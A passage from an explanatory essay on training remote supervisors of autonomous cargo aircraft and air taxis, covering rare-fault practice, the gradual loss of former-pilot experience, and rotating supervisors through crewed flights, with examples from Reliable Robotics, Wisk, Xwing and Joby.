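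Supervisors cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies and training with rare events known only to the trainer. If supervisors repeat the same lost-link exercise every six months, they may get good at that exercise but struggle when a real aircraft does something else. An approved programme could meet the FAA's requirements and still have this weakness.

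### When the first supervisors retire

Bainbridge noticed that the people who monitored automated plants in her day had often once run them by hand. She wrote that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Reliable Robotics could face this problem because it wants to start with experienced pilots. They would bring judgement about weather, traffic and controllers that they had not learned from the company, and good early results might lead the company to think its own training was sufficient.

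The change would be gradual, with no sudden shift to prompt a review of the training. Suppose a control centre begins with only former pilots, loses a tenth of its supervisors each year and replaces them with people who have never flown. Former pilots would make up 59 percent of its supervisors after five years and 35 percent after ten. If the centre also doubled in size during the first five years, their share would be about 30 percent by the end of that period.

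Former pilots would also lose some of their skills over years at a desk. Their flying experience should help most in the first years, when companies and the FAA are also likely to set the supervision ratio and the training requirements.

Later supervisors who have never flown would not necessarily be worse than former pilots. People trained only for the desk would have fewer habits to unlearn, such as expecting an air taxi to glide like an aeroplane, and they might know the automation better. But a company would need evidence from such people to show that they perform as well, rather than assuming it from the record of former pilots.

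Wisk may be better placed than Reliable to deal with gaps in flying knowledge, which should become apparent earlier because it has tested its interface with non-pilots and wants to recruit from a wider group. That advantage depends on who its supervisors are when the FAA judges the system. If Wisk used mostly pilots in the Texas trial and then hired non-pilots for regular service, the trial would provide little evidence of how the new supervisors would perform. A simple precaution would be to record each supervisor's flying background alongside their results.

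### Practice on crewed cargo flights

A cargo company can preserve some of this experience if it also flies aircraft with pilots on board. Weitering reports that Xwing's crewed Caravan flights supplied data for its autonomous system. Ground controllers could also have practiced on these flights by spending part of each month in the cockpit, but Xwing does not seem to have announced such a plan.

This flying would maintain skills that supervisors need at small airports: judging weather, listening to other pilots on the radio and fitting into the traffic around a runway, as Craig Milliard had to do from the ground at Yolo County. Supervisors would also learn the hills, winds and airfields on the company's routes.

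Rotating through the cockpit would not prepare supervisors for a lost link, because a pilot on board does not need one. It also would not teach them to divide attention between several aircraft or to override an automatic diversion. It could encourage the wrong reflex, since a pilot who feels an aircraft drift takes the controls, while a supervisor has to choose a command. Supervisors who rotated through the cockpit would therefore still need regular simulator sessions. They would also need pilot's licences, so the arrangement would not suit the wider group that Wisk hopes to hire.

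Crewed flights would become scarcer as the company converted its fleet, but it might not need many. Suppose a carrier made 400 flights a week, 360 of them without a pilot on board, and each uncrewed flight lasted an hour and had its own supervisor. If supervisors spent 32 hours a week at their desks, the carrier would need about 11 of them, and each could fly three or four of the 40 crewed flights a week. That would be ample practice, but the carrier would have to keep some pilots on board after it had the technology to fly without them. Reliable could try this with its own cargo airline. It is unclear whether Joby could offer its ground supervisors similar flying.
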